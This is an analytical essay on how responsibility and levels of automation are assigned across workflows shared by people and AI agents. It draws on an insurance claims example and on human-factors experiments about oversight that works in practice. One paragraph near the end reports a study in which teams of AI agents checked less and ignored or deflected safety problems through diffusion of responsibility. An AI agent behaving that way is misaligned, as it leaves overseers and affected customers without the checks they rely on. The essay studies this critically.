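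Several proposals attach responsibility to particular points in the work. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* would divide it among planning, proposing, executing and verifying, and link it to recorded events such as the approval of a plan. *Function allocation for responsible artificial intelligence* would have analysts mark "decision points", where an agent has a choice of action, and "responsibility points", where agents identify the consequences of their decisions. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), written about smaller companies, assigns responsibility to roles and departments. For example, an AI agent may prepare the check of an invoice, but the finance department remains responsible for booking and paying it.

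When the insurer pays a claim automatically, the decision point is the routing agent's choice to pay. A responsibility point could be a weekly meeting where the head of claims reviews a sample of these payments and can restrict what the routing agent may pay. Without such a meeting, naming the head of claims as responsible would tell customers whom to blame but would not make anyone check the payments.

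### Rating permission and reach

Two proposals from 2026 give an AI system more than one rating. In the ExxonMobil scheme of Zheng and colleagues, a system's ability rating (C1 to C5) limits its permission rating (A1 to A5), so a C3 system can be rated A3 at most. Reviewers then lower the permission rating until they find the risk acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the system before using it.

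One of ExxonMobil's systems helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It can plan and carry out tasks with software tools, so its ability is rated C3, but the company permits it only to give advice (A2). The engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and they cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The company permits its drilling-data system to do more (A3) because people can verify and reverse that system's repairs. Because ability and permission are rated separately, the company can change a system's permission without reassessing its ability.

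Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate autonomy, meaning how little human involvement a system needs, from what they call agency, meaning what it can see and affect. "Reach" is a plainer word for the second. Their five levels of reach are:

1. working only with the material that someone supplies
2. using local tools, with no access to outside systems
3. reading outside sources
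4. making outside changes that are easy to undo
5. making outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments

Safin and Balta stress that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who approves it. A payment that the adjuster approved is as hard to recover as one that software made alone.

In one example, autonomy changes while reach stays the same. A public-sector organization used AI agents to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right department. An early design required an expert to confirm every item. The designers dropped this check once the sorting was accurate enough that misdirected items were rare, and the system now refers items to an expert only when its confidence is low.

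Safin and Balta class the emails as reversible and rely on the recipients to catch mistakes. This is a questionable use of their own scale, because a recipient who forwards a misdirected document to the right person has still seen any confidential information in it. Dropping the expert's check also shifted checking to the recipients, which neither rating reflects.

Neither scheme's ratings name the person or department that answers for the outcome, so an organization still has to add that.

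### What to leave out

One objection is that few people would complete such a description. The insurer's table of four stages and three routes has 12 cells. Recording ability, assignment, power to overrule and responsibility in each would take 48 entries, and recording reach would bring the total to 60. Zheng and colleagues kept to five levels per rating to avoid this problem, and their scheme has the advantage over a 60-entry table that a company already uses it.

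Most of those entries would be repetitive, however, so an analyst can name one responsible person for the whole workflow and list only the exceptions. Each mismatch should have its own entry because it creates checking work that somebody needs time to do.

For low-stakes work, the insurer can record even less. If an AI agent names and files photographs, the insurer needs to record only that the agent does this and whom to contact when something goes wrong. It can leave out the ability rating, because a few misfiled photographs will reveal a weak system and do little harm. It can also leave out who may overrule the agent, as long as any employee can move a file back. Before treating the work as low-stakes, the insurer should still check what else the agent can do, since one that can also delete photographs or email customers could do much more harm than one that can only name and file them.

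A refusal or a large payment justifies all four entries. A customer who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know who can change it, and that may be neither the agent that made the decision nor the person who answers for it.

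## How automation early in a workflow limits a later human decision

An adjuster with full authority over a claim may still decide very little about it. Suppose an AI agent condenses a 60-page file on a burst pipe into one page and leaves out the plumber's remark that the pipe had been leaking for months. The customer's policy covers sudden leaks but not gradual ones. The adjuster reads only the summary and pays the claim. Under the insurer's procedure, this counts as a decision a person made without help, but she would have refused the claim if she had seen the whole file.

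A stage's assigned level is the level of automation that a design document or procedure gives it. Its effective level is the level at which it operates, given what the person at that stage can see, change and refuse. Here the assigned decision level is 1 on the ten-level scale, because the software offers no options or recommendation. But if the page contains only facts that favour payment, the adjuster is in much the same position as if the software had suggested a single option, which is level 4. Earlier stages can therefore partly automate a stage assigned to a person, by determining what that person sees.

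Someone always selects the evidence, so selection alone should not count as automating the decision. A human clerk who prepares a claim file also leaves things out, and few people would say that the clerk decides the claim. Selection reasonably counts as raising the effective level of automation only if the missing material could have changed the decision and the person had no practical way to notice the gap. Omitting a plumber's phone number, for example, does not raise the level.

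### Highlighting and filtering

A person later in a workflow can correct an earlier mistake only if the raw data are still visible, so it matters whether an AI agent highlights information or filters it. If the agent overlooks a plumber's remark on page 41 of a document, an adjuster can still find it when the agent has only highlighted three other passages, but not when it has passed on those three passages alone.

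A filter can remove whole cases or remove evidence from a case. A table of agents and automation levels by stage and route shows the removal of whole cases but not the removal of evidence within a case. A claim with a shortened file can have the same agents and assigned levels at every stage as a claim with a complete file.

Highlighting can also work like a filter. An adjuster with five minutes for 60 pages will probably read little besides the highlighted passages. A one-page summary with a link to the full file works more like highlighting if the adjuster has time to follow the link and a reason to do so.

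Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied breast screening software that highlights suspicious features on copies of X-rays. A human reader, who also has the original films, decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Users are told emphatically that the software does not make diagnoses, and its marks appear only on low-resolution copies. Even so, Strigini and colleagues did not assume that the marks had no effect on how readers judged a feature.

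### Counting the frauds that get through

Suppose the insurer replaces its routing agent with a fraud filter. Of 10,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent. The filter flags 80 of these, along with 495 of the 9,900 honest claims, and the insurer pays the rest without involving a person. The adjuster sees only the 575 flagged claims, of which 13.9% are fraudulent, and correctly judges 90% of the fraudulent claims and 90% of the honest ones.

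| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 100 | 9,900 |
| Seen by the adjuster | 80 | 495 |
| Refused by the adjuster | 72 | about 50 |
| Paid | 28 | about 9,850 |

The adjuster catches 72 frauds. Of the 28 the insurer misses, she misjudges eight and never sees the other 20. Even a perfect adjuster would catch only 80, so better training could add at most eight. If her manager looks only at the claims she handled, she appears to catch 90% of frauds, while the insurer catches 72%.

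A person still makes every refusal, but the filter determines which claims that person can refuse. An honest customer has a 10% chance of being wrongly refused if the filter flags their claim, and no chance otherwise.

Highlighting would not necessarily be better. If the adjuster read all 10,000 claims with the same accuracy, she would catch 90 frauds but also refuse 990 honest customers. At 15 minutes a claim, the work would take 2,500 hours instead of about 144. Because the filter shows her fewer claims, it limits both the frauds she can find and the harm from her mistakes.

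### Why the success rates do not always multiply

The figure of 72 comes from multiplying the filter's success rate by the adjuster's: 100 × 0.8 × 0.9. This is valid only if 90% is her success rate on the particular frauds that the filter sends her. Suppose instead that the insurer measured it in a test where she could not see the model's fraud scores. In daily work she sees them and is less suspicious of claims with lower scores:

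| Model's score | Frauds | Share she catches | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 96% | 48 |
| Just above the cut-off | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| Below the cut-off | 20 | She sees none | 0 |

She now catches 69 frauds, or about 86% of the 80 she sees. Multiplying the filter's 80% by her 86% gives the right total, but her rate will change if the filter does. Suppose the insurer lowers the cut-off so that the filter flags 90 frauds. The ten extra frauds have even lower scores, and she catches only five of them, for a total of 74. Multiplying 90% by 86% would have predicted about 78, and using her original test result would have predicted 81.

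Strigini and colleagues give a formula that allows for this dependence. It covers only cases where there is something to find, such as a cancer or a fraud. Let Hf mean that the person misses it, Ms that the machine detects it and Mf that the machine fails to. Then

P(Hf) = P(Hf | Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf | Mf) × P(Mf).

The first term covers what the person misses despite the machine's help, and the second covers what both miss. In the original fraud example, the filter flags 80% of frauds. The adjuster misses 10% of those and all of the remaining 20%, so P(Hf) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.28. With highlighting, P(Hf | Mf) could be less than 1, because she might find a fraud that the software did not mark.

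The difference P(Hf | Mf) − P(Hf | Ms) shows how closely the person's success follows the machine's. It is 0.9 for the fraud filter, and it would be zero if the adjuster did equally well whether or not the software had flagged a fraud. A large difference can mean that the machine influences the person, but Strigini and colleagues warn that it can also arise because some cases are difficult for both.

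They illustrate the formula with invented figures of a realistic size for breast screening:

| Cancers | Share of cancers | Software misses | Reader misses if software detects | Reader misses if software fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Readers miss 18.9% of cancers overall. Combining only the average rates would give 17.5%, which is too low because the software fails most often on the cancers where readers do worst without it. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers the total only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even with perfect software, readers would still miss 16.6% unless they also changed.

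The best cut-off for a filter depends on the person who works after it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an automatic alarm followed by a person who checks it, in places such as cockpits and power plant control rooms. In their mathematical model, the alarm and the person both receive imperfect signals, and their errors partly coincide. Designers usually chose the setting that gave the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and the person together, and that adjusting it to the person's workload can bring large gains.

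For example, a lower cut-off might double the adjuster's queue from 575 claims to 1,150. With no extra hours, she would have half as long for each claim and might miss frauds she used to catch. The insurer should compare cut-offs by how many frauds the filter and the adjuster catch together, and how many honest customers they refuse.

### The data link case

Parasuraman and colleagues considered a similar problem involving several agents in air traffic control. A clearance is an instruction or permission from air traffic control, such as to change route or altitude. A computer on the ground may choose the clearance. Air traffic control then sends it to the aircraft by data link, a digital message system that replaces speech over the radio, and the pilot loads it into the flight computer.

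If sending and loading each take only a keystroke or two, the clearance can pass from one computer to the other without anyone thinking it through. The assigned level of automation requires human consent, since the controller and the pilot can both refuse the clearance, but the effective level may be closer to full automation.

Like the National Research Council, Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a human step at the action stage to check a highly automated decision. This step is meant to catch mistakes before they take effect, which is called error trapping. A pilot who types in a route has to attend to each point along it and may notice a wrong one. Typing takes more time and work than pressing a single "accept" key, but pressing the key doesn't require that attention.

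The paper cites cockpit research on this trade-off, including an experiment that supports the rule less than one might expect. In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992), nine airline pilots flew simulated descents into airports in the northeastern United States. Each descent included five changes of clearance, two of which were deliberately bad. One sent the aircraft into a storm, and the other contained a routing error, such as a runway that did not exist at the destination. The pilots either typed the changes into the flight computer or loaded them with two keystrokes.

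Pilots caught 64% of the routing errors when loading was automatic and 42% when they typed. Hahn and Hansman suggest that typing left pilots less attention for where the clearance would take them. The result is uncertain because it rests on only 52 errors and the difference was not statistically significant. The simulator's keyboard also differed from a real cockpit's, which may have made typing harder. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that typing helps pilots catch errors.

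In an earlier experiment with six pilots in the same laboratory, by contrast, the most automated procedure seemed to make errors harder to detect. But that procedure also used a different display from the others, so the experiment could not show whether the automation or the display was responsible.

How the clearance was presented had a clearer effect than how pilots entered it. When the new route was drawn on the same screen as the weather radar, pilots immediately caught every clearance into a storm. They immediately caught only 52% when they read the clearance as text and 56% when they heard it, although they noticed almost all the others later. The drawing let them compare the decision directly with independent evidence about the weather.

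People who must approve a machine's actions before it takes them can still miss problems in what it proposes. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict. Some clearances had incompatible goals, and others were reasonable but the aircraft's automation carried them out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop what the machine proposed. They did worst when the problem was in how the automation carried out the clearance, particularly when it did more than they expected.

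Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) also found that high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts. A person late in a divided workflow may therefore accept a bad decision because they trust the people before them, not only because they trust machines.

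The data link case supports the concern behind the rule more than it supports the remedy. Consent given with one keystroke can be weak, but requiring more keystrokes does not reliably strengthen it. A person is more likely to catch an error if, when deciding, they also see evidence that could show the decision to be wrong.

### Applying the rule to another department

A pilot who loads a clearance knows the destination, can see the weather and will be on board if something goes wrong. The last person in an office workflow may have none of these advantages. Suppose the insurer lets software choose which claims to pay and, following the rule, has a finance clerk type in each payment by hand. The clerk's screen shows only the claim number, the amount and the account. The clerk might notice a $62,000 payment on a file number typical of small kitchen claims, or a bank account in a stranger's name,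 but couldn't notice that the pipe had been leaking for months.

Sending the clerk the full file would help only if the clerk knew how to assess a claim. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an overseer, drawn from earlier work: causal power (being able to change the outcome), epistemic access (understanding the situation), self-control (controlling their own conduct) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). A clerk who can stop any payment but doesn't understand the payments has causal power without epistemic access.

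A quota can prevent careful review even when the last person is an expert with the full file. An adjuster who must clear 60 claims an hour has one minute for each. If stopping a claim takes 20 minutes of paperwork, each claim she stops puts her 20 claims behind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that having a person review each decision turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. It recommends that, where managers measure throughput, overriding a system should not hurt a person's career.

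*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where a reviewer appears to be in control but cannot exercise independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. Formal authority is the easiest of these to write into a procedure, so the procedure alone is weak evidence of how automated the decision is in practice.

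The rule is still useful in these settings because typing a payment by hand may catch errors in the payment itself, such as an impossible amount. The insurer can catch errors in the decision to pay only by putting the human step where someone has the evidence and skill to question that decision.

### What a real decision costs

An adjuster can regain much of the influence she loses to automation early in the workflow if the insurer gives her the full file, enough time to read it and feedback on how her decisions turned out. Feedback is easy to overlook, but unless someone investigates paid claims, neither she nor the filter's developers will learn about the 20 frauds that the filter let through.

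The main drawback of full human review is the labour it requires. In the original example, the adjuster spends about two hours on flagged claims for each fraud she catches. The other 9,425 claims contain only 20 frauds. Reading them all would take her another 2,356 hours and catch 18 more, at about 131 hours each. If her accuracy stayed the same, she would also refuse about 940 more honest customers. Reviewing every claim would make the decision hers, but it would be hard to justify for small claims.

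A cheaper option is to search only some of the cases the software has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. From October 2027, states will have to pay for part of the benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total. In the simulation, reviewers correct errors before the benefits go out, either by checking problems an AI system has flagged or by searching parts of a case themselves.

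The simulated AI system flags 80% of the errors detectable from the file, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check, so together they correct 64% of the detectable errors. They correct none of the errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, 19 fell below that threshold when reviewers checked only flagged cases, and 26 did when reviewers also searched unflagged cases.

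Checking a flag takes five minutes. An ordinary search takes ten minutes for each part of a case and has only a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. In the 25 jurisdictions where both methods reached the target, searching the riskiest cases without any AI flags typically took about seven times as long as combining flag checks with searches.

A flag can narrow a reviewer's attention. The District of Columbia needed to remove about 57% of its errors, measured in dollars, but the combined method removed 55%, partly because reviewers checked only the flagged problem in each flagged case. An insurer could make the same mistake if it asked an adjuster to confirm or dismiss a suspicious invoice rather than assess the whole claim.

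These results depend on assumptions about an AI system that has not yet been shown to work on SNAP cases. Flags alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below 6%, depending on which kinds of error Chohlas-Wood assumed the system could detect. The simulation also assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to correct any real error the system flags. If subtler errors are harder for both the system and reviewers to catch, multiplying their success rates may not accurately predict the share of errors corrected.

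### Signs of the effective level

An outsider cannot determine the effective level from a procedure but can observe some signs of it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls for explicit tests of reviewing power, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly argues that organizations need ways to evaluate whether oversight works. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and test software, lists measurable indicators. Four signs are especially useful for a divided workflow.

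**Access to evidence** is the easiest to check. An analyst can check whether the adjuster is able to open the original photographs, invoices and emails. If she can't, her decision depends on whatever the earlier agents passed on. If she can, logs may show how often she does. An adjuster who has opened the full file in only three of her last 500 claims is working from the summary, even if the procedure requires her to review the file.

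Time per case can show that a review was too short to be real, but not that a real review took place. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites accounts of military officers who took as little as 20 seconds to approve the outputs of AI targeting systems, using the time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic of the target. Nobody can weigh 60 pages of evidence in that time. But an adjuster who keeps a claim open for 20 minutes may have spent 15 of those minutes on the telephone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the median review time with the time available, which should be more than a competent reviewer needs.

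**The override rate** is the share of the machine's outputs that the person rejects or changes. It means little without the machine's error rate. If software is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer will override it only 1% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a reviewer who never overrides software known to make mistakes is not reviewing. Even if the two rates match, the person may be overriding the wrong outputs. Suppose software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and an adjuster overrides 50 recommendations at random. She would correct only two or three of the mistakes. The analyst therefore needs to know which recommendations the adjuster overrode, and it helps if the adjuster records her own judgement before seeing the software's.

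**Detection of planted errors** is the most direct test. The insurer inserts fake claims or altered files whose correct outcome it already knows, then counts how many of them people catch. If it adds 100 typical fraudulent claims directly to the adjuster's queue in the original example, it tests only the adjuster, who will catch about 90. If it submits them as a customer would, it tests the whole workflow. The filter will stop 20 from reaching the adjuster, and she will catch about 72.

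Planted errors must resemble real ones, because obvious fakes would make the adjuster look better at catching errors than she is. A small test is also imprecise. If she catches 18 out of 20, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. But if the insurer plants too many, fraud becomes more common in the test than in ordinary work, which may change how people behave. Strigini and colleagues raised this concern about trials of breast-screening software, where the proportion of cancers was much higher than the under 1% found in the screened population. The insurer can reduce the problem by spreading a few planted claims over many months. It also needs a reliable way to cancel any payments that result.

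## What experiments show about automating different stages

Since at least 1990, researchers have tested whether people cope better with software that informs them or software that advises them, mostly by giving one person an imperfect aid and observing what happens when it fails. Fewer experiments have involved teams, although these more closely resemble workflows divided among people and AI systems.

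### Wrong information and wrong advice

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury gave people an imperfect decision aid for a simulated air defence task that involved identifying aircraft and deciding whether to engage them. The aid gave some participants status information about a target and others a recommendation. According to Parasuraman and colleagues' 2000 paper, the aid's errors harmed performance more when it gave recommendations than when it gave status information, which participants had to turn into a decision themselves.

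People who receive only information still have to compare it with other evidence and with the actions open to them, so they have a chance to notice that something is wrong. But the result could also have a simpler cause, which is that people can believe wrong information and still make the right decision, whereas following a wrong recommendation always produces a wrong one. If the insurer's model estimates the damage from a burst pipe at $6,600 instead of $6,200, the adjuster will still choose to pay. If software wrongly recommends a refusal and the adjuster agrees, the customer gets nothing. A fair comparison of the two stages would need errors that do equal harm when people believe them.

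Crocoll and Coury's task resembles claims work in that each aircraft was a separate case. So, unlike power plant operators, participants did not have to keep track of a single process for hours.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Human factors researchers call the broader pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes how they tested this idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

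Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with ranks. They ordered the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then ordered them again by result. They counted two conditions as tied if the difference between their results was not statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two such orders agree. It runs from −1, when more automation always goes with a lower result, to 1, when it always goes with a higher one. In the form that allows for tied results,

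τ = (C − D) / √(N × (C + D)),

where N is the number of pairs of conditions, C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition has the higher result, and D is the number in which it has the lower one. If every pair is tied, the experiment shows no relationship and scores 0.

For example, an experiment might compare no aid, an aid that analyses data and an aid that also recommends an action. If people do significantly better with recommendations than in the other two conditions, which do not differ from each other, then N = 3, C = 2 and D = 0, and the score is 2/√6, or about .82. The score would be the same whether recommendations improved performance by 3% or 300%. The averages below therefore show how consistently a result rose or fell with automation, but not by how much.

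| Result | Experiments that measured it | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

The best-supported finding is that automation improves routine performance. The reduction in workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and in two experiments workload clearly rose with automation. The researchers found no degree of automation below which its benefits came without risk, so they rejected the popular rule that a medium level is best.

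They then looked separately at six experiments, including Crocoll and Coury's, that had compared support for analysis with support for choosing an action. In these, the reported correlation with routine performance rose to .68 and the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown fell to −.90. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation takes over some or all of the choice of action. They suggested that choosing actions helps people stay aware of the situation, and advised keeping people involved in selecting and carrying out actions where manual recovery is a serious concern.

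The −.90 correlation is the most striking number in the meta-analysis, but also one of the least secure. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −.82 and −1. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch carried out both. The other seven experiments that measured manual recovery had an average correlation of only about −.17.

Two other experiments also offer some support for a boundary between analysis and decisions. Crocoll and Coury found a similar difference when their aid gave wrong output. The meta-analysis cites a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, with airline pilots, as an example of better routine performance combined with worse performance when the automation failed. Neither experiment contributed to the −.90, which covers only cases where the automation stopped and people had to take over.

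The distinction matters for the insurer because a wrong answer is often harder to notice than a breakdown. If the damage model goes offline, the adjuster sees an empty field and knows that someone has to make an estimate. But the adjuster may not suspect an error if the model prices an antique carpet at $400. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. On average, situation awareness had a weaker correlation with automation than recovery did in the six experiments.

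### Licensed operators in a control room

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the results of the other four and found little support for the lumberjack effect. Routine performance improved with automation in one, worsened in another, and was unrelated to it in the remaining two. Of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured manual performance after a breakdown, and its correlation with automation was zero.

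Zeros are weak evidence here, because the method counts every non-significant difference as a tie and small experiments produce few significant differences. In the experiment with controllers, the 20 participants tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but the difference was not significant (p = .14). One of the other experiments had six participants.

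Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed three-person crews worked in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear control room, where a computerized procedure system helped them test the plant's pressure relief valves. The crews worked once without automation of the procedure and once at each of three increasing degrees of automation. In every scenario, a valve failed to close.

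More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with the stuck valve or change their workload. Their measured situation awareness went up, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), reports that this rise was large but only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = .05). On a separate questionnaire, the operators reported more difficulty with being "out of the loop" as automation increased, and that result was statistically much clearer.

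The slides also describe three other studies of nuclear operations. In an earlier experiment, automating procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance during failures. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and they could ignore the system. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. Experts examined 17 times when operators had probably lost track of the plant, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

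The third was a 1998 study in which experts rated six scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce these ratings from the number and duration of automatic actions in each scenario. They could get almost any rating, depending on how they combined the figures.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the control room experiment:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system did not. A working aid that does more could well make a fault in the plant easier to manage.
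- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were. Someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
- Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own reports of being out of the loop.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in failure performance.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether a gain in ordinary work came at the cost of a loss elsewhere.

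In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied to each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. They saw no reason to treat null results as uninformative, and they suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory is trivially small.

The objection about sample size seems decisive against the strongest reading of the experiment. In a simple comparison of two versions of the system, with eight crews using both, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it were at least about 1.2 standard deviations of the crews' difference scores. Many smaller differences would matter in a nuclear plant. The awareness measure is also doubtful, partly because operators completed it after the scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. Crews that had already dealt with one stuck valve may also have been looking for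 another.

The objection about the valve is less damaging for divided workflows. The insurer's software will often work as designed while the adjuster faces an unusual claim, so it matters in practice how people handle an abnormal case with a working aid, even though the lumberjack effect addresses a different question.

Another set of nuclear experiments found a different effect on situation awareness. Tao, a nuclear engineer, compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. With the most automated version, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload, but they had less situation awareness. Emergency procedures and valve tests place different demands on people, and the experiments may not have measured the same kind of awareness. Together, the results are not enough to predict confidently how much a professional will understand when software does more of the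 work.

### Two people, several kinds of automation

Experiments with teams can also show how communication changes when a machine takes over one person's contribution. Thornton (1992), in *The Effects of Automation and Task Difficulty on Crew Coordination*, had 24 two-person crews fly simulated missions with and without an autopilot. Some crews flew in calm conditions and others in wind and turbulence. An autopilot mainly automates action implementation, because it flies the course or altitude the crew has chosen.

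The crews reported less workload with the autopilot, but only one of three measures of flying accuracy improved. They also had to solve a problem during the flight. In wind and turbulence, they solved it less well with the autopilot, although the autopilot should have given them more time to think. How often and how well the crews coordinated also changed, and better-coordinated crews tended to perform better. Measuring only flying accuracy would not have revealed the autopilot's effect on problem solving.

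The most relevant experiment for a divided workflow varied which stage was automated. Wright's 2002 dissertation, *The Effects of Automation on Team Performance and Team Coordination*, used a simulated air defence task in which two people protected a base. One watched a radar display and fired missiles at enemy aircraft. The other used information from reconnaissance aircraft to classify each approaching aircraft as enemy or friendly. Wright published the experiment in 2005 with David Kaber, who had supervised the dissertation.

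The task therefore included a handoff between people. If defending the base is the reference task, classifying an aircraft is analysis, and firing at it implements a decision that depends on that analysis. The person at the radar needed the other person's findings to do the job well.

Wright compared four conditions with different amounts of automation for information acquisition, information analysis and decision selection. The difficulty of the teams' task also varied with the number of aircraft. Outside observers rated each team's coordination, and team members rated their own workload.

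| What Wright automated further | Effect on the team |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Team members talked less overall, and passed on more information for each request they made |
| Information analysis | Observers rated coordination more highly |
| Decision selection | The team defended the base better when there were few aircraft, but workload was higher |

Talking less could mean that a team was working well or that it had stopped sharing what it knew. The change in the ratio suggests that the teams were working well, because members more often passed on information without being asked. *Factors Influencing Team Performance* (Salcinovic, Drew and colleagues, 2022), a review of 46 studies from business, sport, the military and other fields, found that communication and supportive behaviour were associated with better team performance. It defined supportive behaviour as the ability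 to anticipate what colleagues need. In Wright's teams, automation that removed the need to keep reading out data also seemed to leave more time for discussing the situation and planning.

The gain from decision automation disappeared when there were more aircraft. An insurer might see something similar if it tested a recommendation tool in a quiet month and then relied on it after a storm. Workload was also higher even though software was helping with the decision, possibly because people had to examine the software's choices as well as follow the battle. The ratings alone are not enough to confirm this explanation.

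Wright's experiment is one of two in the 2014 meta-analysis in which workload clearly rose with automation. The correlation was .91, the value for four conditions when workload rises with automation in five of the six pairs of conditions and is tied in the sixth. The correlation between automation and routine performance was zero. The experiment provided the meta-analysis with no data on situation awareness or recovery after a breakdown, so it cannot show which stage is safest to automate if the software may fail.

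Wright suggested that earlier studies of automation and teamwork contradicted one another partly because automating different stages has different effects. Many of those studies compared older and newer aircraft cockpits, which differ in several kinds of automation at once. If automating one stage reduces communication and automating another improves coordination, the result of such a comparison will depend on the mix of automation in each cockpit. Describing a team's automation by stage is therefore useful even for people who doubt that levels of automation can predict performance.

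### AI agents as members of the team

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, replaced most of the team with software. One person worked with four simulated drone agents that photographed soldiers, and had to ensure that each soldier was correctly marked as friendly, enemy or neutral. Every participant worked under four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent did after finding a soldier | What the person did |
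|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing further | Chose the label |
| Advice | Suggested a label | Chose the label |
| Consent | Preselected a label | Confirmed or changed it |
| Veto | Marked the soldier | Could review and change the mark |

Agents found and photographed soldiers in all four conditions, so information acquisition was highly automated even in the condition called "manual". The conditions differed in how much of the labeling decision the agent made. The design can therefore be used to compare levels of automation within one stage, but it cannot show whether an agent should supply evidence or recommend a label. The name "veto" is also misleading, because Rebensky and colleagues matched that condition to level 7 on the ten-level scale, where the software acts before the person can object.

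The analysis covers 41 of the 49 people who completed the study. Rebensky and colleagues excluded six of the others because their trust ratings, or the number of photographs they took themselves, were far from the average. They treated taking photographs by hand as a sign of distrust. Excluding outliers can give a clearer picture of a typical participant, but people who trust an agent far too much or hardly at all are especially important for oversight, and an insurer cannot exclude the adjusters who accept everything.

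Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams made up entirely of AI agents on software and consulting tasks and found that they could act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help.

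Srinivasan and colleagues found that an AI workflow can lose some of its checking simply because several agents share the work. A second AI agent in the claims workflow may therefore add less protection than its designers expect, unless one agent has a clear duty to act on problems. The study did not vary which stage each agent performed, so its results cannot show whether checking suffers more when a team divides analysis or when it divides decisions.

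### People who meet a case at a handoff

In most of these experiments, the participant who carried on by hand after the automation failed had been using it to do the same task. Even in Wright's experiment, which divided the work, both team members followed the same attack from beginning to end and could talk to each other. A finance clerk who sees only an amount and an account number has not followed the claim in this way.

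This difference makes some of the findings easier to apply than others. Crocoll and Coury's result should apply fairly well to an adjuster, who also judges separate cases with the help of imperfect software. Whether the software offers evidence or advice can affect a decision even when the case is new to the adjuster. The finding that people lose track of a process when they stop choosing actions is harder to apply, because an adjuster who receives a finished file was never following the claim and so has less awareness of it to lose.

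Skill loss could be milder or more severe than the experiments suggest. In the insurer's workflow, adjusters decide a tenth of the claims by hand, so they keep practising while software pays the rest. If the software fails for a day, they should be better prepared than an operator who has only watched a screen for months. But they usually see large or doubtful claims, so they may be slow to settle 900 small ones. They would also have to read each file from the beginning.

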